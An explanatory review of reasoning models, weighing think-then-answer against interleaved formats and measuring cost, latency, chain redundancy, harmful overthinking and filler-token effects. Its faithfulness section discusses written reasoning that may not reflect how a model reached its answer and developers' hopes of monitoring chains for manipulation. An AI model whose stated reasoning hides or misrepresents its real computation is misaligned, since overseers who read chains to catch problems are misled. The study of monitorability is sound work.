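# Long reasoning before the answer and interleaved alternatives: cost, accuracy and faithfulness

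## How think-then-answer works and what its critics object to

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. In the usual format, think-then-answer, the model finishes the whole chain before it starts the answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have all built models that work this way, with large gains in mathematics and programming. Critics object that the format wastes computation, keeps people waiting and produces a chain that may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Some propose interleaved reasoning, in which stretches of reasoning alternate with early conclusions, a plan, or calls to a tool such as a search engine.

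### Why written steps help

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce one token, the model runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers and gets a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the stack again. Every token gets the same number of layers, however hard it is to predict. If a model must begin its reply with the answer to a long sum, it has to do the whole sum in one pass through the layers.

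In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed language models' poor arithmetic partly to this limit and got around it without changing the architecture. They trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering. For 29 + 57, the first line of the scratchpad adds 9 + 7 and records a 6 and a carry of 1. The next adds 2 + 5 plus the carry and records an 8. The model then writes the answer, 86. Each line needs only a small computation, and the model can read the earlier lines as it writes the next. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely at nine and ten digits, while models with one did better the larger they were. On evaluating polynomials, using a scratchpad raised the accuracy of a 137-billion-parameter model, prompted with four examples, from 8.8% to 20.1%.

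Theorists later made the argument precise for transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, if it answers at once, can solve only problems that a logic circuit of fixed depth can solve. Such a circuit does most of its work in parallel. With T written steps, the transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can solve, including those in which every operation needs the result of the one before, such as squaring a number repeatedly. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds considerable power on sequential problems.

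These theorems describe what some setting of the model's weights could compute, but training may never find that setting. Also, not every task is serial. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports a benefit from written steps on its serial benchmarks and none on the tasks a model can do in parallel.

### From worked examples to reinforcement learning

Scratchpads mostly needed special training data, but *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The sample reply works out that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6 to get 11. With eight such examples, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On single-step problems, the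 gain was tiny or negative. Models far below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored worse than they did without them.

In one of their control tests, the model replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation it needed. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both scored about the same as no reasoning, so the steps helped only when they had content and came before the answer. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) offers a reason why the dots failed: filler tokens make the computation wider, whereas a chain of thought makes it deeper, because the model reads back what it has just written. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) likens the reasoning tokens to program variables that hold intermediate values, though its evidence comes from two synthetic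 tasks and one small model.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that score well. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, while GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, solved 12%. o1's accuracy rose both with more training and with more time spent reasoning.

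OpenAI gave few details of the method, but DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the recipe for the first version, R1-Zero, an instruction tells the model to put its reasoning between a pair of "think" tags and its answer between a pair of "answer" tags. The tags are plain text, so software can cut the output at the closing think tag and show or hide what comes before it. The model writes 16 outputs for each question. A program then checks whether the tags are in place and whether the final answer is correct, either by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code against tests. The check on the answer is an outcome reward, which depends only on the result and not on the reasoning.

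The training algorithm turns each reward *r* into an advantage *A* by comparing it with the other outputs for the same question:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 outputs have their tags in order, but only 4 are correct. Those 4 earn 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

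The advantage applies to the whole output, so if the answer is right, a pointless detour gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. The reward doesn't penalize length either. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training while its responses grew steadily longer. They also became harder to read, mixing English and Chinese within one chain. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek conceded that R1 still overthinks simple questions.

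### Three objections and a defence

The first complaint is cost. Providers bill for reasoning tokens as output whether or not the customer sees them, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide written for GPT-5.5, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands per response. In the guide's sample bill, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. A response can even hit its token limit before any visible text appears, and the customer still pays for the tokens used.

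Think-then-answer also makes users wait seconds or minutes for a response, according to *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). *PLANTAIN* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2025) adds that a user whose question the model has misread must wait through the whole chain of reasoning with no chance to correct it.

The last objection concerns faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. An outcome reward doesn't depend on faithfulness, and a model can sometimes work through several steps without writing any of them down, so the steps it does write may not be the ones it used. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) tests models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. When answering immediately,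 Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

The same figures also support think-then-answer, since even the better model missed two thirds of the three-step questions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts to rule out memorised answers. It found that models could not combine two newly learned facts without writing out the steps, but did well when they wrote them. The main argument for think-then-answer is that hard problems need intermediate work, and that work has to happen somewhere. According to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, a model that answers in one pass has no scratch work, no checking and no way to change its approach halfway.

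Defenders also value reasoning that people can read. Wei and colleagues checked 50 chains that ended in a correct answer and found all but two logically and mathematically sound. They called the chain an "interpretable window" into the model, but acknowledged that nobody could yet fully characterise the computation behind an answer. OpenAI hoped to monitor o1's chain for signs of manipulation, "assuming it is faithful and legible", and for that reason declined to train the chain to follow company policy. It also declined to show users the raw chain. Anthropic returns only a summary or an empty field. The developers of these products are therefore best placed to inspect the reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to run, and those who run it can read all the reasoning between the tags.

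Addressing one objection may not address the others. For example, Anthropic's customers can leave out the reasoning summary so that the answer starts streaming sooner, but they still pay for every reasoning token. Claims that a format responds sooner, costs less in total or makes the stated reasoning more faithful each need their own evidence.

### One question in four formats

Suppose someone asks a model how many people live in the city where the composer of *The Magic Flute* died. Answering takes three steps (Mozart, Vienna, the population of Vienna). Suppose also that the model learned Vienna's population from texts written in the early 2020s, when the city had about 1.9 million people. The population has since passed two million.

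| Format | What the model writes, in order (hidden reasoning in italics) | What the user sees, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Think-then-answer | *Mozart composed The Magic Flute. Mozart died in Vienna. Vienna has about 1.9 million inhabitants.* About 1.9 million. | Nothing until all three steps are over, then the answer |
| Partial answers | *Mozart composed The Magic Flute.* The composer is Mozart. *Mozart died in Vienna.* The city is Vienna. *Vienna has about 1.9 million inhabitants.* About 1.9 million. | The composer after the first step, the city after the second, the number after the third |
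| Plan first | *There are three things to find, in order.* I will identify the composer, then the city of death, then the population within the city limits. *Mozart. Vienna. About 1.9 million.* About 1.9 million. | The plan almost at once, then nothing until the answer |
| Reasoning between searches | *First, the composer.* Search result: Mozart. *Next, the place of death.* Search result: Vienna. *Now a current population figure.* Search result: just over 2 million. Just over 2 million. | Often only the answer, after three searches; some products show a short note before each one |

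The second row follows Xie and colleagues, who instruct the model to give a partial answer as soon as it is confident of an intermediate result. A user who knows that Mozart is wrong, or who only wanted the name of the city, can stop reading early. But partial answers that look right can have faulty reasoning between them. One of the paper's examples is a puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model's five partial answers all match the answer key, yet its reasoning calls one character a knight "since he always lies". The key itself is impossible because it labels Mia a knave, which would make her statement true, so no valid reasoning could have led to it. This is a single, odd case from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it shows that partial answers can match the key even when the steps are invalid.

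A plan lets the user object before the long reasoning begins. Someone who wanted greater Vienna, suburbs included, would notice "within the city limits" in the plan and correct it. In Liang and colleagues' format, the user accepts or rejects the plan, and after a rejection the model writes a different one. In their experiments, another language model played the user. A plan is harder to write than the short preamble that OpenAI recommends to developers who want visible text sooner, because a preamble can serve that purpose without telling the user anything they could act on.

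Reasoning between tool calls is an older idea, familiar from a framework called ReAct, and it is the only one of the four formats that brings in new information. Each search returns an observation, which is information from outside the model that the next stretch of reasoning can use. The first three formats all end on 1.9 million because they draw on the same memory, and showing its contents earlier or in a different order does not update them. A user who corrects a plan does add information, but it comes from the user, not the format.

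This difference is easy to miss because "interleaved" has several meanings. Anthropic reserves "interleaved thinking" for reasoning between tool calls and treats the progress notes that some of its models write for the user as a separate feature. OpenAI uses the same phrase both for visible text between stretches of reasoning and for reasoning between tool calls. Xie and colleagues mean partial answers without tools. An accuracy gain from looking things up is therefore not evidence that partial answers help, even when both are called interleaving. A search also helps only if what it finds is accurate, and an out-of-date page about Vienna would reintroduce the 1.9 million figure.

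## Measuring what long reasoning costs and how much of it is unused

Customers pay for the tokens in long reasoning, and users wait for them. The tokens also take up space in the model's context, and generating them uses memory and energy. A change of format can reduce one of these burdens without changing the others.

### Four separate costs

Providers charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. They bill reasoning at the output rate, even when it is hidden. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small models are far cheaper. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, costs $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

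The price per token is a poor guide to the price of a task, because models differ in how many tokens they generate. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra costs more per token than earlier models but less per task, and it got better results in several evaluations with far fewer output tokens.

The wait for the first visible text depends on how many tokens the model writes before it and how fast it writes them. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a speed of 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5. Vercel, which routes requests to many providers' models, lists 47 tokens per second on its *GPT-6 Astra* page.

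Reasoning counts towards a model's context window, which is the most text it can take into account at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000, so a single chain of a few thousand tokens takes up little of the space. Chains add up when they stay in the conversation. In the multi-step example in OpenAI's guide, the model's reasoning is removed from the context after each step. Anthropic's current models keep it, and the customer pays for it again as input on every later turn. This matters most for agents that work through many steps.

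Memory and energy are harder to quantify. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token so far, so a longer chain needs more memory, and every extra token takes computation and electricity. Customers of a hosted model don't see memory and energy as separate charges. On most of its current models, Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one, although Haiku 5.5's prices rise fivefold once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) note that long chains take processor time and energy, but they measure neither. People who run an open model on their own hardware pay for memory and energy directly and would have to measure them themselves.

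### A 46-second example

Suppose a model generates 50 tokens per second and writes 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before a 300-token answer. The user sees nothing for the first 2,000 / 50 = 40 seconds, and the answer takes another 6, for a total of 46. At $40 per million output tokens, the response costs 9.2 cents, of which 8 cents pays for reasoning. The example leaves out the prompt, which would add a little to both the cost and the wait, and the latency, which Vercel lists as 3.4 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

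If the model writes the same number of tokens but the visible text starts 17% of the way through, after 391 tokens, the user waits about 8 seconds for it to start. The last token still arrives after 46 seconds, and the bill is still 9.2 cents. The user benefits only if the early text is useful before the rest arrives.

| Change to the example | First visible text | Last token | Price of the output |
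|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 seconds | 46 seconds | 9.2 cents |
| Visible text starts 17% of the way through | 8 seconds | 46 seconds | 9.2 cents |
| Model writes half as much reasoning | 20 seconds | 26 seconds | 5.2 cents |
| Customer pays for 2.5 times the speed | 16 seconds | 18 seconds | 18.4 cents |

The last row uses Anthropic's price for "fast mode", which delivers up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second from Claude Fable 5.2 at twice the price. OpenAI also sells an "Ultrafast" service at three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. Anthropic halves its prices for large batches of requests that don't need an immediate reply. Only the shorter chain in the third row is both faster and cheaper.

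Anthropic's customers can leave out the reasoning summary, which saves the time spent sending it before the answer. But the model must still write all 2,000 tokens before it starts the answer, so most of the 40-second wait remains and the bill stays the same. Users also have nothing to read until the answer begins.

### How much of the chain the model needed

Making the chain shorter is safe only if the model doesn't need all of it. Zhai and colleagues measured this by cutting chains short. They define the redundancy of a correct chain as the share of its steps that they can remove from the end with the model still giving the correct answer:

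redundancy = 1 − *k* / *N*

A chain's redundancy is 1 − *k*/*N*, where *N* is the number of steps in the chain and *k*, the critical step, is the smallest number of opening steps after which the model can answer correctly. If a chain has 50 steps and the first 10 are enough, its redundancy is 1 − 10/50, or 80%.

The critical step is the earliest point in a reasoning chain at which the model gives the right answer when forced to stop and answer. To find it, the researchers split the chain into steps at blank lines and before words such as "So", "Wait" and "However", and merge very short pieces with the piece before. They then give the model the problem, the first step of its own chain, the marker that ends its reasoning and the opening words of a final answer. The model has at most 64 tokens to complete the answer, which leaves little room for more reasoning. The researchers repeat this with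 the first two steps, the first three and so on. For chains of more than 30 steps, they test about 30 evenly spaced points.

They tested four models. DeepSeek-R1 is the largest, and R1-Distill-7B is a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's chains. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking come from Alibaba's Qwen team. Each model wrote three chains per problem for 60 GSM8K word problems and 150 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems at five difficulty levels. Of the 2,520 chains, 1,880 ended in a correct answer.

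| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MATH-500, hardest level | GSM8K, outside judge | MATH-500, outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 69% | 59% | 58% | 58% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 91% | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 68% | 61% | 46% | 34% | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91% | 91% | 83% | 34% | 31% |

When the model completed its own shortened chains, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step was enough for at least half of the correct chains. Harder problems needed more of the chain. R1's critical step averaged 1.6 at the easiest level of MATH-500 and 19.0 at the hardest. Even at the hardest level, between 46% and 85% of the steps were redundant. Counting words instead of steps changed the averages by less than five points, so the figures roughly apply to tokens too.

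One R1 chain has 86 steps and a redundancy of almost 99%. The problem is to find *a* + *b*, given that the domain of log *x*² is *x* < *a* or *x* > *b*. In its first step, R1 works out that *x* can be anything except 0, so *a* and *b* are both 0. In the other 85 steps, it derives this again in different ways, considers whether "log" means the natural logarithm, and tries a different reading of the expression before returning to 0. Another R1 chain, for a problem about converting between number bases, has 45 steps and zero redundancy, because each step makes a new substitution.

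Redundancy depends on the model as well as the problem. QwQ was among the most redundant models on nearly everything, and its redundancy varied little between chains for the same problem; R1's varied more. Zhai and colleagues take this to mean that QwQ writes at length by default, while R1 writes more when it has trouble solving a problem.

### Why other measures give lower figures

For the last two columns of the table, Zhai and colleagues repeated the test but gave the shortened chains to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length, and told it to work only from the reasoning provided. Redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3 it fell by almost 60 points, which they attribute to Qwen3 being unusually good at drawing an answer from text in its own style. Qwen3 may instead be able to solve many of these problems from the question alone, while GPT-4o mini can't. In that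 case the lower figure is a better estimate of how much of the solution the shortened chain already contained.

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, measured how much a model writes after it has reached its final answer. Across five models, this was 41–52% of reasoning tokens, well below most of the figures for forced stopping. Some gap is expected, because a model that is interrupted may give the right answer before it would have reached it on its own.

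In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built 2,700 problems about networks of up to 160 points, such as finding the cheapest way to connect a set of streets. For each response that contained the correct answer, a second language model located where that answer first appeared. On every graph task they report for QwQ-32B, more than 88% of the tokens came before that point on average, leaving less than 12% after it. By contrast, the same model could have done without 91% of its steps on MATH-500.

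One figure depends on when QwQ writes the answer, and the other on when it could give the answer if forced to stop. Nobody ran the forced stops on the graph problems, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the measure and how much from the task. The task probably matters a good deal, because finding the largest group of fully connected points among a hundred takes a lot of bookkeeping, and a model is unlikely to guess the result after one step.

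Zhang and colleagues still found what they consider waste in the text before the answer. In much of that text the model checked its own work, and in most cases fewer than 30% of the checks found an error. That figure probably overstates the waste, because they count a check as effective only if it correctly identifies a mistake. Checking a correct step therefore always counts as ineffective, even though the model can't identify in advance which steps contain mistakes.

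Cutting only from the end misses repetition earlier in the chain. Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, removed or merged low-value steps wherever they occurred, then removed the stated result and had a model work out the answer again from the remaining steps. The chains became 31–53% shorter with little loss of accuracy. The chains came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that reasons step by step when prompted but had no special training to reason at length. Even chains of this older, usually much shorter kind contain text that the answer doesn't depend on.

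### What redundancy leaves out

Redundant steps can be identified only in hindsight, because finding the critical step requires the finished chain and the answer key, and a model has neither while it is reasoning. Zhai and colleagues tried stopping R1 as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number, a simple rule that needs no answer key. This cut the text by 68%, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because R1 often restates an intermediate number before it does the last calculation.

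Better rules exist, but they save less than the hindsight figures suggest. A rule from Min and colleagues saved 26.2% of all generated tokens on average without reducing accuracy. In the 46-second example, 61% redundancy would mean 1,220 unnecessary reasoning tokens, which take 24 seconds and cost about 5 cents. Saving 26.2% of the whole output would cut about 600 tokens, or 12 seconds and 2.4 cents.

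The definition also counts lucky guesses. The critical step is the first step after which the forced answer is right, even if later forced answers are wrong. If the model guesses correctly after one step and would have answered wrongly after each of the next nine, the critical step is still the first.

The redundancy score covers only chains that reach a correct answer, although the customer pays for wrong ones too. This leaves out 640 chains, a quarter of the total, including some of the most expensive. When Zhai and colleagues sorted R1's MATH-500 chains by length, only 44% of those in the longest tenth were correct, so more than half of the chains in that tenth have no redundancy score. By the average lengths they give, that tenth holds about 41% of all the text R1 wrote on the benchmark.

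Averaging over chains also gives a short chain for an easy problem as much weight as a long one. A customer who wants to know how much of the bill is avoidable should give long chains more weight. On MATH-500, QwQ's critical step came at step 7.2 on average and its chains averaged 46.1 steps, so about 84% of all the steps in its correct chains were redundant, compared with 91% when every chain counts equally. For Qwen3, the figure falls from 91% to 85%.

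A more basic problem is that Zhai and colleagues always gave the models at least one reasoning step. When one step is enough, the model may have found the answer in that step, or it may not have needed the step. Results from Min and colleagues suggest that models can often answer easier problems without reasoning. When prompted to skip its reasoning, Qwen3-30B-Thinking still scored 91.8% on MATH-500, compared with 94.4% with full reasoning. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, its score fell from 83.3% to 60.0%. R1-Distill-7B lost more on both, falling from 90.0% to 79.0% on MATH-500 and from 50.0% to 20.0% on AIME.

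The two tests aren't quite the same, since a model that skips its hidden reasoning can still show some working in its answer. When told to skip its reasoning, a third model, Nemotron Nano 8B, wrote more than twice as many tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 62.8%. Even so, Qwen3's scores make it hard to treat its 91% redundancy as proof that it found each answer early and then kept writing. Many of the questions may not have needed written reasoning. A model that keeps writing after it finds the answer should stop sooner, whereas easy questions could go to a cheaper model or a setting with no reasoning.

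Two further experiments in the same paper add little support. In one, Zhai and colleagues deleted a single step from a chain, which changed the answer for at most 8.9% of the steps they tried. But later steps usually build on the missing step's result, so a reader can recover it. In the other, they kept only the end of each chain. The last 5% of a QwQ chain was always enough to recover the answer, which is unsurprising because chains tend to end by stating it.

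The paper's figures for R1 on MATH-500 also don't match, and it doesn't explain why. The main result is 69%, but an appendix that varies how the chain is split gives about 76% at every setting, including the one used for the main result. The paper describes the appendix figures as within 0.3 points of the reported value. The seven-point gap doesn't undermine the conclusion that redundancy is high, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences between models.

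### Whether outcome rewards favour endless reasoning

Zhai and colleagues think the outcome reward causes redundancy because it is the same for a correct answer after 10 steps as after 1,000. They support this with a theorem about a simplified model of reasoning. A problem requires *K* pieces of progress. At each step the model can attempt a piece of progress, which succeeds with probability *p*; idle, for instance by rephrasing what it has already written; or stop and answer. It earns a reward of 1 if it has made *K* pieces of progress when it stops, and 0 otherwise. According to the theorem, no strategy with a finite average length is optimal. Intuitively, a model that stops may have stopped too soon, while another attempt carries no penalty and might succeed.

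As stated, the theorem is false. A model that keeps trying until it has succeeded *K* times and then stops earns the reward with certainty, so no other strategy can beat it, and it needs only *K*/*p* attempts on average. If *K* is 3 and *p* is one half, that is six attempts. The proof wrongly treats the number of attempts as independent of their outcomes, although the setup lets the model choose each move based on what has happened so far. The proof also contains a counterexample. To improve on a strategy that stops too early, it constructs one that continues until the *K*th success, and that strategy also has a finite average length.

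A weaker claim still holds. If the model can't detect whether an attempt has worked, each further attempt makes a correct answer more likely. Suppose the problem needs one success and *p* is again one half. The chance of being right is 50% after one attempt, 97% after five and 99.9% after ten. It never reaches 100%, so no fixed number of attempts is best. But the eleventh attempt adds only 0.05 percentage points, so there is very little incentive to continue. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, detecting correct answers imperfectly.

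Both versions also assume that extra steps can't do any harm. In the simplified model, an attempt either adds progress or changes nothing, and idling is always safe. Real models sometimes reach a correct answer, keep reasoning and end on a wrong one, which is called harmful overthinking. Suppose each step after the correct answer has a 1% chance of permanently making it wrong. After 50 such steps, the chance that the answer is still correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A reward for correct answers alone would then favour stopping early, even without a separate penalty on length. The argument therefore depends on how much length actually reduces accuracy.

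If extra steps are harmless and the model can recognise success, the outcome reward doesn't depend on length. A model that stops at the *K*th success and one that continues for another hundred steps both get a reward of 1. Training then puts no pressure on the model to drop the extra steps, whereas even a tiny length penalty would favour the shorter run. This is enough to explain why redundant text can persist, but not where it comes from. The measurements can't settle the question either, because according to the paper all four models were trained without regard to length, so there is no model with a length penalty to compare them with.

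## Testing whether longer reasoning improves accuracy

When researchers compare long outputs with short ones, the short ones are usually more accurate. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), for example, reports higher average accuracy for shorter answers. This doesn't mean that the extra length causes the errors.

### Why long outputs are more often wrong

Models write more on problems that are hard for them, and also get more of those problems wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in about 1,000 tokens each and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard ones in about 8,000 tokens each and gets 50 right. Its long outputs are far less accurate than its short ones, even if stopping early on the hard questions would have made it get even more of them wrong.

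Comparing several attempts at the same question solves only part of the problem. The model may find a good method immediately in one attempt, but take a wrong turn in another and write at length trying to recover. The wrong turn then causes both the length and the error.

Researchers can avoid this by comparing outputs that take the same approach at different lengths. They can also control the length directly, for example by cutting the reasoning short or changing the effort setting, which many providers offer to adjust how much a model reasons. The first method shows whether extra text helps once the model has a plan, while the second also captures any benefit from dropping a bad plan and trying another.

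### Same plan, different length

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, matched the approach. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired a shorter output with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. Both outputs were the model's own, with nothing rewritten. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. For each group of models, Wang and Reid then calculated

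Δ = accuracy of the longer outputs − accuracy of the shorter outputs

The table gives their results on MATH-500 in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. They repeated the matching with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, on a sample that included one more independently trained model.

| Models | Δ, original judge | Δ, Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 that DeepSeek distilled from R1 | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
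| 13 independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| 5 models that don't reason at length | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

For the independently trained reasoning models, Δ was −0.005, or −0.5 percentage points. Length looks much more harmful when plans are not matched. For Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252.

The R1-distilled models gained about two points on MATH-500, and the 8-billion-parameter one gained 4.6 points on GSM8K. Models that other groups had trained from the same starting point with the same recipe gained nothing, so Wang and Reid attribute the effect to DeepSeek's particular weights. Some models that don't reason at length also gained on GSM8K, including Mistral 7B, which gained 7.9 points. On MATH-500, changing the judge turned a negligible gain for the models that don't reason at length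 into a loss, although Wang and Reid write that changing the judge only sharpened their findings.

They also had a language model label what the extra text contained, without telling it which outputs were correct. Checking was more common when the longer output was right and the shorter one wrong than in the opposite case, both in the distilled models and in the independently trained ones. Restating and elaborating were no more common. Zhang and colleagues counted most checks as ineffective because the checks found no error, but these results suggest that checking is still the most useful part of the extra text. The evidence is a correlation, though, and a model that is already reasoning correctly may have more worth checking.

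Matching plans also excludes the cases in which length could matter most, where a model switches from a bad plan to a better one or drops a good plan. The near-zero result therefore applies only to writing more within one approach, and a larger reasoning budget could still help or hurt accuracy.

### The same reasoning in more words

In a second experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote reasoning chains from four models, producing a concise and a verbose version of each with the same facts and operations. They hid the numbers in both versions and had the model complete the words "The answer is". The verbose version usually gained 1 to 4 points.

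They tested 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and used two methods to check that the versions were equivalent. The verbose version did better under at least one method in 25 combinations. Requiring only one method is generous, and the count falls to 20 with the language-model judge alone. A few effects were much larger, in both directions. On puzzles about coin flips, the verbose version lowered Qwen3-30B's score by 20.6 points and raised Qwen3-32B's by 16.4.

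This result is compatible with the matched-plan result because hiding the numbers changes what the extra words do. In one problem, someone has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles the rest. The concise version is little more than "6 + 8 = 14" and "14 − 5 = 9", so almost nothing is left without its numbers. The verbose version still describes buying, giving away and doubling, which helps the model work out what to do with the numbers in the question. In the matched-plan experiment, the shorter output keeps its numbers, so a longer description adds nothing the model lacks. Both results fit the view that extra text helps when it adds information the model doesn't already have. The matched-plan result is the better guide to ordinary use, since models don't normally work from reasoning with the numbers removed.

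### Useful content or extra computation

Written steps could help because of what they contain, or because each extra token lets the model do more computation before it answers. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by replacing the steps with filler, such as the rows of dots that Wei and colleagues tried.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two older commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly. Newer models can benefit. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a string of numbers before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%, with no written reasoning. On Greenblatt's three-step questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 34% with filler and, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 18% without it. *Reading Between the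 Dots* also finds that the benefit of filler levels off and then declines at very long lengths.

The kind of filler also affects accuracy, which is hard to explain by extra computation alone. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. On four-digit multiplication with ten worked examples, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours cut it from about 90% to almost zero. No kind helped with multi-step arithmetic, where the model scored close to zero anyway.

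Wang and Reid compared filler with real reasoning on GSM8K, using six models. A worked solution of about 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly. Padding it to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points. Reasoning of about 139 words was 2 to 25 points more accurate than the padded version on every model.

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) replaced a model's partial reasoning with equally long reasoning about a different question. Accuracy fell by about 18 points for both models they tested, more than when they used shuffled or random tokens. Extra computation alone can help some recent models when they write no steps, but most of the benefit of a chain of thought comes from its content.

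### Losing a correct answer

The content of the reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured how often harmful overthinking happens by stopping the chain after every step and forcing an answer, much as Zhai and colleagues did to measure redundancy. They count a question as a case of harmful overthinking if any forced answer is correct but the final answer is wrong.

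| Model and test | No reasoning | Full chain | Stopped at first correct answer | Correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each. In each test, both models reached a correct answer and then lost it on at least a fifth of the questions, yet they still scored 19 to 33 points higher with their full chains than with no reasoning. Calculating the fourth column, like calculating redundancy, requires the answer key.

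Like redundancy, the loss rates also include lucky guesses. Qwen3 wrote about 125 steps per GPQA question, so a model that wavers between four options has many chances to land on the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in their tests with images, harmful overthinking occurred on 24% of solved open-ended questions and 11% of solved multiple-choice ones. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the open-ended questions may also have been harder. AIME answers are hard to guess, but the exam has only 30 problems, so its rates are imprecise.

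Models that reason about images also lost correct answers. The rate was 3.9% for DualMind-VLM on a test about diagrams and 23.3% for R1-VL on MathVision, a set of visual math problems. Most of these losses came from misreading the image or from faulty logic, and calculation errors were not the main cause for any model on any benchmark. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, even though herring increased in its own explanation.

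The longer a model continued after its first correct answer, the less likely it was to still be right. After about 100 more steps, the chance was around 20%. But models tend to continue that long when they are having trouble, so this figure, like a simple comparison of long and short outputs, doesn't show that the extra steps caused the errors.

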